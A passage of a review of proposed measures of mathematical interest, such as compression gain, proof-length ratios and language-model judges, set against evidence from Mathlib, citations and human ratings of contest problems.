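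In general, if n proofs contain an argument of b lines whose statement takes s lines, and each citation takes one line, the gain is nb − (b + s + n). The 12-line argument is worth stating as soon as two proofs use it, which saves 8 lines. A two-line argument with a two-line statement saves nothing until a fifth proof uses it. Barkeshli and colleagues give a more general formula, which they take from research on software that writes programs. For a body of work P and a new lemma or definition A,

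U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A).

Shorter proofs are much easier for a machine to find. A prover with 10 possible moves at each step may have to try 10^20 sequences to find a proof of 20 steps. If a new lemma cuts the proof to 10 steps, the prover has 11 possible moves at each step, and the number of sequences falls to 11^10, or about 26 billion. But when the lemma doesn't help, the extra move makes the search for a 20-step proof nearly seven times as long. A library therefore can't keep every lemma that saves a few lines.

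Compression gain can detect value that a measure of novelty would miss, as in Gangloff's example of a reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many proofs. However, an argument that has appeared only once always has a negative gain, because stating it separately makes the library longer. *Peano* (2022) describes a program that learns proof tactics and counts a tactic as useful if it would have helped with many past problems. The paper contrasts this with Erdős's lower bound for R(k), from which mathematicians could learn the value of random choices after a single example.

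### Compressing everything that can be proved

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose a measure that also counts statements nobody has proved yet. They hypothesize that a theorem is useful if adding it to the library makes many more statements provable within k steps, for some fixed k. The library must also stay short, or one could add everything. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" gains nothing, because the result is about as long as the hundred theorems. An ugly variant of a known theorem gains nothing either, unless it is shorter or helps to prove more.

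Nobody can compute this for infinitely many statements, so Bengio and Whitammer suggest substitutes. One is to count how often other proofs use a theorem. Another is to train a model on the library and judge the library by how well the model guesses which other statements are provable.

This leads them to value surprise. If the model gives a statement probability p of being true, a proof of it carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. Before anyone has settled the question, the expected surprise is

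p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which is highest, at 1 bit, when p is one half. The reasoning is the same as in a game of guessing a number from 1 to 1,000, where asking about the middle of the remaining range finds the answer within ten questions.

Expected surprise is a poor measure of interest for some statements. A model would probably assign a probability of 1/2 to the 10^15th decimal digit of π being even, so that statement would get the maximum score, though the answer would tell us almost nothing else. If a model assigned the Riemann hypothesis a probability of 99 per cent, the expected surprise from a proof or refutation would be only 0.08 bits. Bengio and Whitammer offer surprise as one indicator among several, and their essay reports no experiments.

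### Nested definitions in Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues tested a related idea, that the mathematics people value is unusually easy to compress with layers of definitions. Their model is the way we write numbers, where a few abbreviations make large numbers much shorter. Writing 999 takes 999 strokes, but only 27 symbols if we add symbols for ten and a hundred. Adding a symbol for a thousand lets us write numbers up to 9,999 with at most nine more symbols.

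This works for strokes because their order doesn't matter. Aksenov and colleagues prove that when order does matter, and the number of abbreviations grows only polynomially with string length, abbreviations can shorten the hardest strings by at most a constant factor, because there are too many different strings. Order matters in formal proofs, so one might expect them to resist compression too.

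The team then measured about 460,000 definitions, theorems and other items in Mathlib. They compared the length of each item's text with its length after replacing every reference with its full content, down to Lean's basic terms. The text was typically 50 to 120 words and symbols long, regardless of how many layers of definitions it was built on. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest item reached about 10^104 terms. This pattern resembles the strokes much more than the ordered strings.

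By contrast, some theorems state that a large, randomly chosen formula with many yes-or-no variables is false for every choice of values. Computer scientists believe that proofs of such theorems usually have to be exponentially long, whatever definitions people invent. Aksenov and colleagues place these theorems outside human mathematics.

The Mathlib data fit the researchers' theory but are weak evidence that people value mathematics because it compresses. Contributors split long proofs into lemmas for good style, and any large computer program built in layers would also expand enormously when written out in full. The researchers compared Mathlib with mathematical models, but not with a library of theorems that nobody values.

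Aksenov and colleagues suggest guiding an exploring program with a score they label T₀, for "taste". It is the expanded length of an item, including its proof, divided by its written length. This rewards work that rests on many layers of definitions, even when the work is trivial. Mathlib's theorem that zero is an infinitesimal number has 8 words and symbols but expands to 3.6 × 10^31 terms, because the number system involved is complicated to construct. Its T₀ is therefore about 4.5 × 10^30. They acknowledge that the score may favour abstraction for its own sake.

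### Long proofs of short statements

Another proposed measure of interest is the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. Gangloff reports that Patel and colleagues used this ratio in a 2026 system for discovering mathematics. Aksenov and colleagues also propose it, and call it I₀, for "interest". A statement of 30 symbols with a proof of 3,000 has a ratio of 100. The ratio is high for simple claims that take a lot of work to prove, and Aksenov and colleagues expect it to be very high for Fermat's Last Theorem.

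Routine calculations also score high. The value of the millionth prime can be stated in one line, but proving it by crossing out multiples takes millions of steps, so it scores far higher than Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

A more extreme example, which Aksenov and colleagues credit to Sam Buss, is the theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that in a sufficiently rich and consistent system, any proof of this theorem has length at least about √k. If k is 10^100, the statement is short but its proof needs on the order of 10^50 symbols, and introducing definitions can't get around this. Changing k gives endless similar theorems, few of which would interest anyone individually.

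The ratio also depends on how people divide up their work. If a lemma does nearly all the work, the famous theorem that follows from it may have a one-line proof and a low score. Barkeshli and colleagues avoid this with a measure they call efficiency. They picture mathematics as a network whose points are the provable statements, where each deduction links a group of premises to a conclusion. A proof is then a set of links leading from the axioms to the theorem. The efficiency of a statement P is

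E(P) = m(P)/l(P),

where l(P) is the length of the statement and m(P) is the smallest total length of all the statements in any proof of it. Padding a proof no longer raises the score, and moving steps into a lemma no longer lowers it. But nobody can compute the minimum over all possible proofs, and Pudlák's result applies to every proof, so the theorems about 0 = 1 still score far too highly.

A theorem's position in the network may help. Aksenov and colleagues adapt PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. In their version, an imagined reader wanders through Mathlib. At each step, with probability α, the reader moves from an item to one that it uses. Otherwise the reader jumps to a random item, favoring those with high T₀ and I₀. An item's new score is the share of time the reader spends there. An isolated theorem about 0 = 1 would be reached only by jumps, while a lemma that supports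 many high-scoring theorems would also be reached from each of them.

However, a wanderer who keeps following references ends up at basic logical terms such as "and", which everything uses. Aksenov and colleagues say that α would need careful tuning to prevent this. They leave the comparison with human judgments to later work.

### Difficulty and distance from known conjectures

Some systems select statements that are hard to prove, without measuring the proof's length. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) describes one of them, LeanConjecturer, which uses a language model to write new statements based on Mathlib files. It discards any that Lean's automatic tactics can prove. From 40 files it produced over 12,000 candidates, of which about 3,700 were valid and passed this filter.

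Gangloff points out that how hard a result is for a given prover "says as much about the prover as about the result". For example, everyone can see that 101 pigeons won't fit into 100 holes with at most one in each. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that with resolution, a basic rule used by many automated provers, the proofs of such statements grow exponentially longer as the number of holes increases, so they would be extremely hard for a prover restricted to that rule.

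Das scores conjectures without trying to prove them. A language model turns each conjecture into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. Das then calculates how far a new conjecture's list x is from a cluster of known conjectures, using the Mahalanobis distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the known lists and Σ describes how they vary. With only one number per conjecture, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the known conjectures average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new one at 16 is 3 units away.

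An embedding reflects a statement's wording and subject, so rewording a conjecture can change its distance without changing the mathematics. The distance also doesn't measure whether the conjecture matters, and one of Das's examples looks new but fails for an uninteresting reason.

The example came from HypothesiX, Das's conjecturing program, and concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Apart from 3 and 5, the smaller prime of each pair leaves remainder 5 on division by 6, and the larger leaves remainder 1. The number of pairs is therefore roughly limited by the number of primes with remainder 5 or the number with remainder 1, whichever is smaller. HypothesiX generalised this from 6 to any multiple Q of 6 that is not divisible by a square larger than 1. It added up the limits from all pairs of remainders that differ by 2 and share no factor with Q, and conjectured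 that the number of twin prime pairs never exceeds this total by more than 2.

Das checked the conjecture for Q = 30 and Q = 210, with primes up to a million, and proved a weaker version, but the original is false. A counterexample is Q = 30,030, the product of the primes up to 13, when only primes up to 13 are counted. All of them divide Q, so the total is 0, yet there are three twin prime pairs: (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13).

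### Problems at the edge of a learner's ability

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a learner should look for whatever improves its own ability to compress. Its reward is the number of bits it saves by learning something. For example, the first 1,000 squares take up to 20 bits each to store separately, or up to 20,000 bits in total. A learner that discovers the rule behind them can replace the list with a short program and save nearly all of those bits. It gets no further reward for seeing the list again, and none for seeing a list of coin tosses, which has no rule to find.

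The reward therefore steers a learner away from both what it already knows and what it can't learn. But mathematicians have no special interest in the values of 17n² + 4n + 11, and the learner would make about as much progress on them as on the squares. And once the learner has mastered Euclid's theorem, it gets no further reward from the theorem.

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They prove, under certain assumptions about how likely different programs are, that expected future progress depends exponentially on how recent the last breakthrough was. Experiments with three simple models of computation supported this. If the same were true of research, an explorer should stay with subjects that have recently produced breakthroughs. But the theorem is about programs,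 and mathematicians often return to a problem after decades without a breakthrough.

Poesia and colleagues built a theorem-proving system on a similar principle in 2024. Their system, Minimo, uses the formal language from the *Peano* paper and learns without any human proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues explain how it trains. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The conjecturer, a language model, writes a batch of new statements.
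2. The prover searches for proofs by sampling many sequences of steps and pursuing the most promising.
3. For each proof it finds, the system calculates how probable the prover had considered those steps. A low probability means that the statement was hard.
4. If a search fails, the system treats any intermediate results it reached as if they had been the goals, so that the prover can still learn from them.
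5. The prover trains on the successful proofs, and the conjecturer trains to write statements that the prover can only just prove.

Suppose the prover finds a four-step proof and had given the steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.02, so the statement was hard. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the product becomes 0.66, and the conjecturer has to produce a harder statement.

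In 2025 Dong and Ma applied the same idea to large language models in a system called STP. Chen and Li report that conjecturers in such systems tend to drift towards artificially complex theorems, as Bailey and colleagues' Conjecturer did. These systems also give an important open problem no credit until the prover can solve it.

Chen and Li's remedy is to reward variety. They treat theorems as a network that links statements with similar meanings, and the conjecturer moves from known theorems to their neighbours. For each pair of neighbours they calculate a diffusion similarity, which is roughly how much random walks from the two theorems tend to reach the same places. Two versions of one arithmetic identity would be very similar, so the conjecturer gains little by adding the second. This should reduce repetition, but a varied collection of theorems can still contain nothing important.

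### Programs that learn to score concepts

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer to search for the scoring rule itself. It introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory one step at a time. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, most in the style of HR, and it sends conjectures to the automatic prover Z3.

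For example, one rule turns a relation into a new one by requiring that a suitable value exist. Applied to z in x × z = y, it gives "x divides y". Another rule counts the cases that satisfy a condition, which gives the number of divisors of y. Requiring that number to be 2 gives the primes. But there can be hundreds of possible moves at each step, and most don't lead to anything useful.

To choose among them, the program uses a scoring function I(m, S), which gives a value to each concept or statement m in the current theory S. The team judged scoring functions by how much known mathematics they helped to rediscover. Each step earns 1 point if it produces something on a fixed list and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the function that maximises the expected value of

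r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later discoveries count. *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?*, a blog post about the work, explains that the list for number theory had 180 entries, from basic facts about equality to Goldbach's conjecture.

The scoring functions are short Python programs. A method called EvoAbstract uses a language model to write new programs based on the best ones so far, and FERMAT tests each in 16 runs. The method keeps four separate populations of programs to preserve variety. After every eight rounds, a language model extracts useful code from the best programs and adds it to a library for later programs to use. FunSearch, an earlier method, evolves programs without such a library.

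The blog post gives the average number of listed items that each method found per run, from three starting points:

| Method | Zero, "next number" and equality | Richer arithmetic | Field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best of HR's measures | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
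| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The system rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors when it started from zero, the next-number operation and equality. With the richer start, it also found powers and primes. The third start was a number system with 27 elements, in which adding three copies of any element gives zero. From this start, it found the operation of adding three copies of an element, but not the conjecture that the result is always zero.

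Evolved programs clearly beat HR's fixed measures, especially from the richer starting point. The library of reusable code seems to matter less, since FunSearch did better without it from two of the three starting points. The blog post attributes this to "abstraction lock-in", in which programs become too similar once the library has settled. One of the reusable pieces resembled HR's applicability measure, and another was a version of novelty.

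The results support the claim that a computer can learn to rediscover concepts from a list that people have written, which is narrower than the blog post's conclusion that interestingness can be learned. Evolution selected the programs for finding concepts on that list, while HR's measures had no such training, so the comparison favours the evolved programs. A program that invented a fruitful concept missing from the list would get no credit for it.

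### Ten criteria for a discovery program

Barkeshli and colleagues set out ten criteria for a program that discovers mathematics autonomously:

1. It works in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that can be verified.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, in the sense of being hard to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
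5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It selects a few of its proposals as discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection, which can be numerical, such as a compression gain.
8. It produces a research programme, which requires a sense of what may be within reach and the taste to evaluate it.
9. Independent criteria, such as human evaluation, support its choices.
10. It keeps making discoveries as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge.

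The measures in this section mostly address the seventh criterion. They can't satisfy the ninth by themselves, because a program that selects theorems by compression gain will naturally select ones that compress well.

Barkeshli and colleagues asked three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4 Pro, to rate five systems or families of systems against the criteria. All three rated FERMAT as proposing definitions and selecting discoveries, and Minimo as not proposing definitions. None rated any of the five as fully meeting the eighth criterion. But their ratings often differed. When asked whether AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, could keep making discoveries indefinitely, one model answered yes, one partly and one no.

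### Dependence on a library or a learner

All of these measures rate interest relative to a particular library or learner. The lemma that saved 85 lines did so because the library already contained nine proofs that it could shorten. In a library with only one of those proofs, the same lemma would make the text longer. Mathlib covers some subjects much better than others, so a measure based on it will tend to favour lemmas from those subjects. Minimo's measure changes faster than one based on a library, because each round of training alters what is hard for the prover.

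Bengio and Whitammer consider all provable statements, so their approach doesn't depend on one library. But like counting a theorem's consequences, it is open to the objection that someone must first decide which statements matter.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest judging a program by its progress on a large, simply described class of problems. For instance, the program could receive randomly chosen polynomial equations and have to find their whole-number solutions or argue that finding them is intrinsically hard. A lemma would then be valuable if it helped with many equations. This is a firmer standard than the program's own estimate of difficulty, and the problems never run out. But someone still has to decide that equations are worth solving and choose which ones to include.

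They also consider that the network of all proofs may have no special features that distinguish the mathematics people value. They compare mathematics to the history of life, which depends on chance events as well as natural laws. If which mathematics people value depends partly on human history and human minds, a program would need to learn about people as well as proofs to identify it.

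## Predicting which results and problems people find interesting

Mathematicians leave a record of what they value when they name a theorem, put it on a list or announce it in the introduction to a paper. Gangloff fitted formulas that predict such choices, while Mishra and colleagues asked people to rate problems and compared their ratings with those of language models. Records of choices are plentiful and come from real work, but people choose results for many reasons besides interest. Ratings measure interest directly, though they usually come from a few people and cover a few problems.

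### Theorems that people single out

Gangloff took 237,115 hand-written theorems from Mathlib and recorded three ways in which people had singled some of them out:

- Contributors list 3,205 of them as main results at the top of the files.
- Another 414 appear on at least one of four lists that people maintain alongside Mathlib, including Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
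- The documentation gives 1,684 of them a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

For any two of these groups, only 3 to 10 per cent of the theorems in either group belong to both.

Gangloff computed 15 features for each theorem, all of which are available as soon as someone has proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, how improbable its wording is according to a language model, and how much it differs from earlier statements. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement and the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. One feature measures how evenly a theorem draws on different subfields. It is 0 if the theorem draws on only one subfield, 1 if it draws equally on two, and 2 if it draws equally on four. Gangloff converted each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a proof counts as long only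 if it is long for that subfield.

The predicted interest of a theorem x is a weighted sum,

I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x),

where each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. Suppose there were only two features, with weights 2 and 1. A theorem at the 90th percentile for the first and the 40th for the second would score 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. It would rank above a theorem at the 60th and 80th percentiles, which would score 2.0. Gangloff found the weights with logistic regression, which assumes that people are more likely to single out a theorem if its score is higher. The tests always used files that had played no part in fitting the weights.

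### Features against a language-model judge

Gangloff compared the formula with a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The model was told to rate how significant or central working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff hid the theorems' names from the model, since a name can reveal that a theorem is famous. The table gives the AUROC within subfields.

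| Score | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

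All 15 features together predicted interest better than any single feature did. A theorem's later use predicted interest poorly, and adding it to the other features made no measurable difference. A program can therefore apply the formula to a theorem before anyone else has used it.

Even with an AUROC of 0.783, a reader would have to sort through many other theorems to find the main results, because only about 1.4 per cent of the theorems are main results. A subfield of 1,000 theorems with that proportion would have about 14 main results, and each would rank below about 214 of the other theorems on average.

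The comparison in the table favours the features, because the judge had no access to the proofs. When Gangloff gave it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on main results and named theorems, and beat them by 0.045 on listed theorems. This lead doesn't seem to come simply from memorising famous statements, because it was about the same for the undergraduate curriculum as for the lists of landmarks, and the judge did slightly worse than the features on named theorems. Gangloff concludes that the judge's advantage comes from knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians commonly teach and survey. That knowledge is less helpful for a new theorem, which isn't yet in any curriculum.

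### How much the choices have in common

The fitted weights give a theorem a higher score if its proof is long relative to its statement and rests on a long chain of earlier results from several subfields. Novelty and explicit hypotheses also raise the score. These criteria are close to some of the accounts of depth, but the distance between the subfields made no difference. Gangloff measured distance by how rarely Mathlib uses two subfields together, and by how rarely papers belong to both. Neither measure tests well whether people value distant connections, because a successful connection leads people to use the two subfields together, which makes them look close.

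To see whether the three groups of choices reflect the same preferences, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights to all of them, plus a small correction for each group. The share is the fraction of a group's above-chance signal that remains without its correction. For main results, the AUROC was 0.758 with the shared weights and 0.783 with the correction, so the share was

(0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258/0.283 = 91 per cent.

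It was 99 per cent for listed theorems and 98 per cent for named ones.

These figures reflect only what the 15 features measure, so disagreement about anything else would not lower the share. Each group's choices also helped determine the shared weights, which makes the test easier. Weights from the listed theorems alone gave an AUROC of 0.737 on main results, a share of 84 per cent, and weights from the named theorems alone gave 0.706, a share of 73 per cent.

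When Gangloff gave each subfield its own weights, they predicted its choices no better than weights from all the subfields together, and often slightly worse. The test therefore gave no evidence that an algebraist and a probabilist value different things, as Gowers's two cultures do. But it could miss small differences, because each subfield provides fewer examples, which makes its own weights less accurate.

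Individual authors had their own preferences. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors stated in their introductions, and used each half of an author's papers to estimate separately how that author's preferences differed from the common weights. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the settings, compared with at most 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. But allowing for an author's preferences raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

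### Other libraries and research papers

Metamath and HOL Light are older proof assistants with their own libraries and communities. Gangloff applied Mathlib's shared weights to both, using the five features that all three libraries have. On the theorems from Wiedijk's list in Metamath, the AUROC was 0.769, almost as high as the 0.778 from weights fitted to Metamath. On theorems named after people in HOL Light, Mathlib's weights had an AUROC of 0.749, higher than the 0.715 from HOL Light's own weights.

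This is weaker evidence of agreement between communities than it seems. Wiedijk's list is one of the four that helped determine Mathlib's weights, and many of the theorems named after people are the same in each library. The test therefore partly shows that a famous theorem has similar features in different formal languages. The weights failed on theorems with other kinds of names. In Metamath, these are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and Mathlib's weights tended to rank them below unnamed theorems (AUROC 0.416).

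Prediction was harder for research papers. Features of the statement had barely beaten chance at identifying the results that authors state in their introductions, but the judge scored 0.669 from the statement alone. Adding features of the proof raised this score by only 0.017, partly because informal proofs omit much of what they depend on, so several of the most useful features were missing.

### Forecasting later choices

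People had made many of these choices long before Gangloff collected them, so the judge and the formula might have been detecting reputation. To check this, Gangloff used Mathlib's edit history to recover the four lists as they stood on four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, then ranked the theorems that were not yet on them. The features predicted later additions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge with 0.85 to 0.89. But most of the additions were classics, such as Roth's theorem on three-term progressions, and predicting that curators will eventually list a classic is quite different from predicting which new theorem will matter.

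Citations are closer to what a research program would need to predict. When a later paper refers to Theorem 3.2 of an earlier one, its authors have picked out that result. Gangloff studied 4,244 papers with both cited and uncited results. The features predicted which results were cited with an AUROC of 0.569, the judge with 0.591, and the two together with 0.601. A simpler method reached 0.625 using only whether the authors had stated a result in the introduction and which label they had given it (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma). Adding the features and the judge raised this by 0.025, so they provide a little information beyond the authors' own choices.

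The papers might also have been in the language models' training data. To rule this out, Gangloff collected 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the models were released. For results stated in introductions, the judge's AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.702 and the features' from 0.526 to 0.590, whereas both should have fallen if memorisation explained the earlier results. Gangloff attributes the improvement to better data, since many of the older files were incomplete. This is good evidence against memorisation, but the judge could still be relying on how authors word their main theorems rather than on the mathematics.

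### Definitions

Mathlib's contributors also mark 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main ones. The features available at the start predicted these poorly (0.609), and the judge did worse (0.549). Later use alone reached 0.677, although it added nothing for theorems.

Gangloff then checked whether the form of a definition could predict how much people would use it. The task was to identify which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be among the 10% most used in a later version of Mathlib. Once the formula included how much people already used each definition, the other features did not improve the prediction. They were also little or no help in predicting which definitions would have the largest growth in use.

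People may still be able to judge a definition early. One early sign that the Legendre symbol was a good notation was that it respects multiplication, but none of Gangloff's features would detect that. A program with only these features could not tell a promising definition from a useless one. Gangloff suggests that the program should keep new definitions provisionally, try to state and prove things with them, and judge them by the results. This takes more work than computing a score, and the program would still need a way to decide which results matter.

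### Close variants of a theorem

A program that invents theorems also has to choose among many versions of the same idea. To test this ability, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of theorems that people had singled out, and kept the variants that a prover could prove. Euclid's theorem, for example, can be written as "for every n, some prime is larger than n". A special case might fix n at 1,000, a weaker version might require only that the larger number be prime or a square, and a trivial variant might add "and 1 + 1 = 2". The model also wrote generalisations.

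Each of the 1,467 groups contained a real theorem and its variants, typically six statements in all. A formula fitted for this task ranked the real theorem first in 55 per cent of groups, compared with 34 per cent for the judge and 21 per cent for a random choice. But nearly all of its success came from features that measure how improbable a statement is given the preceding text in its file. A file's author writes that text to lead up to the theorem, so it reveals which version comes next, but a program that has just invented a theorem has no such text.

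Without those features, the formula ranked the real theorem first in 33 per cent of groups, and even this modest success reflected how the language model writes variants rather than why people prefer the original. Gangloff left one type of variant out of the fitting, removed the features that most directly revealed how the model had built a variant, and tested the formula on pairs containing the missing type. It chose the real theorem over weaker versions 55 per cent of the time and over generalisations 56 per cent, where chance would give 50, but over special cases only 16 per cent.

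The leak matters much less for the main results in Mathlib, because Gangloff got an AUROC of only about 0.5 on them using the same features alone.

### Choosing a theorem for other reasons

Gangloff argues that being singled out is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for interest, because a result that nobody ever singles out is hard to call interesting. But people also name, list and cite theorems for other reasons. They tend to cite a well-known author's result more than an equally good one by someone less visible. They usually name a theorem after whoever came first, even if a later version is cleaner. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class, and a paper may cite a dull lemma because a proof depends on it. An interesting result can also go unnoticed in a paper that few people read.

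Gangloff answers that these distortions affect different records. An author's fame influences names and citations, for example, but it doesn't determine which results contributors mark as the main ones in a file. If the same features predict all the records, no single distortion is likely to explain the pattern.

However, most of the remaining Mathlib theorems are minor lemmas, so all three groups differ from them in another way. When Gangloff also paired the chosen theorems with other lemmas from the same file, mostly of similar size, the features ranked the chosen theorem higher in only about 60 per cent of pairs, and the judge did so in 65 per cent. Much of the formula's success may therefore come from separating substantial theorems from minor lemmas. This would be useful for documenting a library, but less so for choosing between two serious results.

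The features also leave out a problem's history, including how long it had been open and what people had tried. The speakers in Philadelphia gave this history as their main reason for valuing Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Contest problems rated by people and models

Asking people directly avoids some of these difficulties. Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants thought about ten problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and how difficult each one was, from 0 to 100. Of the 18 problems in the study, eight came from American school contests, eight were altered versions of those, and two were controls. One contest problem was to find the tenth number Lucius says when he counts backwards from 100 by sevens, and the altered version was to find the fifth.

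The researchers gave the same problems, generally 20 times each, to 12 language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Qwen family. These included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. R², the square of the correlation between a model's average rating of each problem and the participants' average, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Mistral's models agreed best with people about interest, but most of them matched people's difficulty ratings less closely than the other families did.

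Two random halves of the participants agreed at an R² of 0.72, which Mishra and colleagues treat as the ceiling. But by the same reasoning as for the British mathematicians, a perfect model of the participants' shared opinion would reach about 0.92 against the average of all participants, so the best model did not outperform a perfect predictor. All these figures are rough because there were so few problems, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.72 runs from 0.53 to 0.87.

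### The spread of opinion

A model can match people's average rating without reflecting how much they disagree. Mishra and colleagues compared models' ratings with people's using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the ratings in one set must move to match the other. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates it 50 every time. Both averages are 50, but the distance is (30 + 10 + 10 + 30)/4 = 20.

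The distance between two halves of the participants was 9.5. Most models were between 16 and 22 from the participants, including GPT-5 at 21.2 and o3 at 21.9. The closest was Mistral 7B, a small and much weaker model, at 12.4, but this was at temperature 1, which makes a model's answers fairly random. At temperature 0.3, its distance rose to 19.0. Mistral 7B probably resembled a varied group of people largely because its answers were more random, not because it represented different points of view.

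Pooling the ratings of three Mistral models and o3 reduced the distance to 9.1, about the same as the distance between two halves of the participants. The result was similar when the researchers chose the pool using some of the problems and tested it on the rest. They recommend that systems for mathematical discovery use several models. A pool may help avoid one model's blind spots, but a matching spread of ratings doesn't show that the models disagree for the same reasons as people.

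### Difficulty and reasons

The models' ratings of interest closely followed their ratings of difficulty. The R² between the two averaged 0.47 for individual participants, but it was above 0.8 for most of the models and 0.96 for o3. Noise may explain part of this gap, since each participant rated only ten problems, once each. But a program that relies on a judge that treats hard problems as interesting could fail in the same way as the Conjecturer that Bailey and colleagues rewarded for difficulty.

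Four of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. On the school contest problems, they wrote more before giving a high rating for interest than before giving a low one, perhaps because difficulty increased both the length of the reasoning and the rating. On harder problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the length of the reasoning no longer correlated with the rating.

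To learn why people find problems interesting, a member of the team asked 48 competitors at the 2024 Olympiad to rate the importance of 11 criteria, such as whether the result is surprising or connects to other areas. Their ratings of each criterion ranged from "not important" to "very important". When the researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, most models gave only one or two different answers per criterion. Only two Mistral models came close to the competitors' distribution of answers. The competitors also rated four problems each, but most problems received only one or two ratings, too few to compare with the models' ratings.

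The competitors' most common reasons for finding these problems interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. The second reason fits good contest problems, which should be accessible to a clever teenager, but not Mathlib, where the theorems people single out tend to rest on long chains of earlier results. A program that learned from one group could therefore make poor choices for the other.

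### Problems that models wrote

Mishra and colleagues also had three models write 90 contest problems. They removed 12 faulty ones, all by Mistral 7B, and had 30 new participants rate a sample of 24 without knowing who or what had written them. Mistral 7B's problems averaged 59, o3's 62 and a Qwen reasoning model's 63, but the differences were not statistically significant. The highest-rated problem, with an average of 83, was to count the four-digit numbers whose digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions. These participants rated no human-written problems, so we can't tell from their ratings whether people write better ones.

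One of the highest-rated problems is faulty as printed. It gives the equations d = −2w + 17 and 2d − 6w − 6 = 0, plus two more that determine i, and the task is to find the remainder of d divided by i. The solution is d = 11.4 and i = 3, but remainders normally require whole numbers. Participants still gave the problem an average rating of 75, so many of them probably rated it without solving it.

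The models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best correlation with the human ratings was 0.34, which was not statistically significant. Models whose ratings had closely matched people's on human-written problems showed no clear advantage on these. With only 24 problems, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. A program that writes its own conjectures has to judge problems like these, so good performance on human-written problems is not enough to show that it can.

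### Relying on a model's verdict

Researchers already use language models to select and evaluate mathematics. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an earlier project that used Google's Gemini to choose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures about integer sequences, with "mathematically interesting" as one of the criteria. *MECA* (2026) presents a system that generates conjectures and uses critic agents to assess the research value of each proposal. In *COMPOSE* (2026), a GPT-4 model scores generated theorems for mathematical content, technical depth, novelty, precision and specificity, though a theorem could score well on all five and still be pointless.

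The models that Gangloff and Mishra and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better judges. *ProofJudge* (2026) tests some newer models, but on proof quality rather than interest. It uses 218 pairs of early and final versions of items that contributors submitted to Mathlib, where the final version reflects the reviewers' comments. Each model scored the two versions separately. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the final version higher in 80.8 per cent of pairs, though it had helped to select pairs with significant differences, which may have favoured it. Even the weakest model scored the final version higher in 63.5 per cent of pairs, so all the models detected some of what reviewers want from a proof.

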